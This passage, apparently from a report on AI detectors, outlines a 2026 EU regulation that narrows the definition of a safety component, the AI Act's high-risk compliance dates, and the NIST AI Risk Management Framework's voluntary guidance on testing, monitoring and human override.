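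The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has since narrowed the definition. A safety component must now either be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or be something whose failure would endanger them. A detector that protects a medical device might still meet the second test. The regulation also treats high-risk systems that satisfy certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but this does not extend to its accuracy requirements.

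As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change could matter a great deal for detectors.

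The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it should test systems under conditions similar to those of deployment, document the limits of those tests and monitor the systems in production. They should also assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that no longer performs as intended. The framework sets no numerical limits, so each organisation has to decide how many errors make a detector "not dependable".
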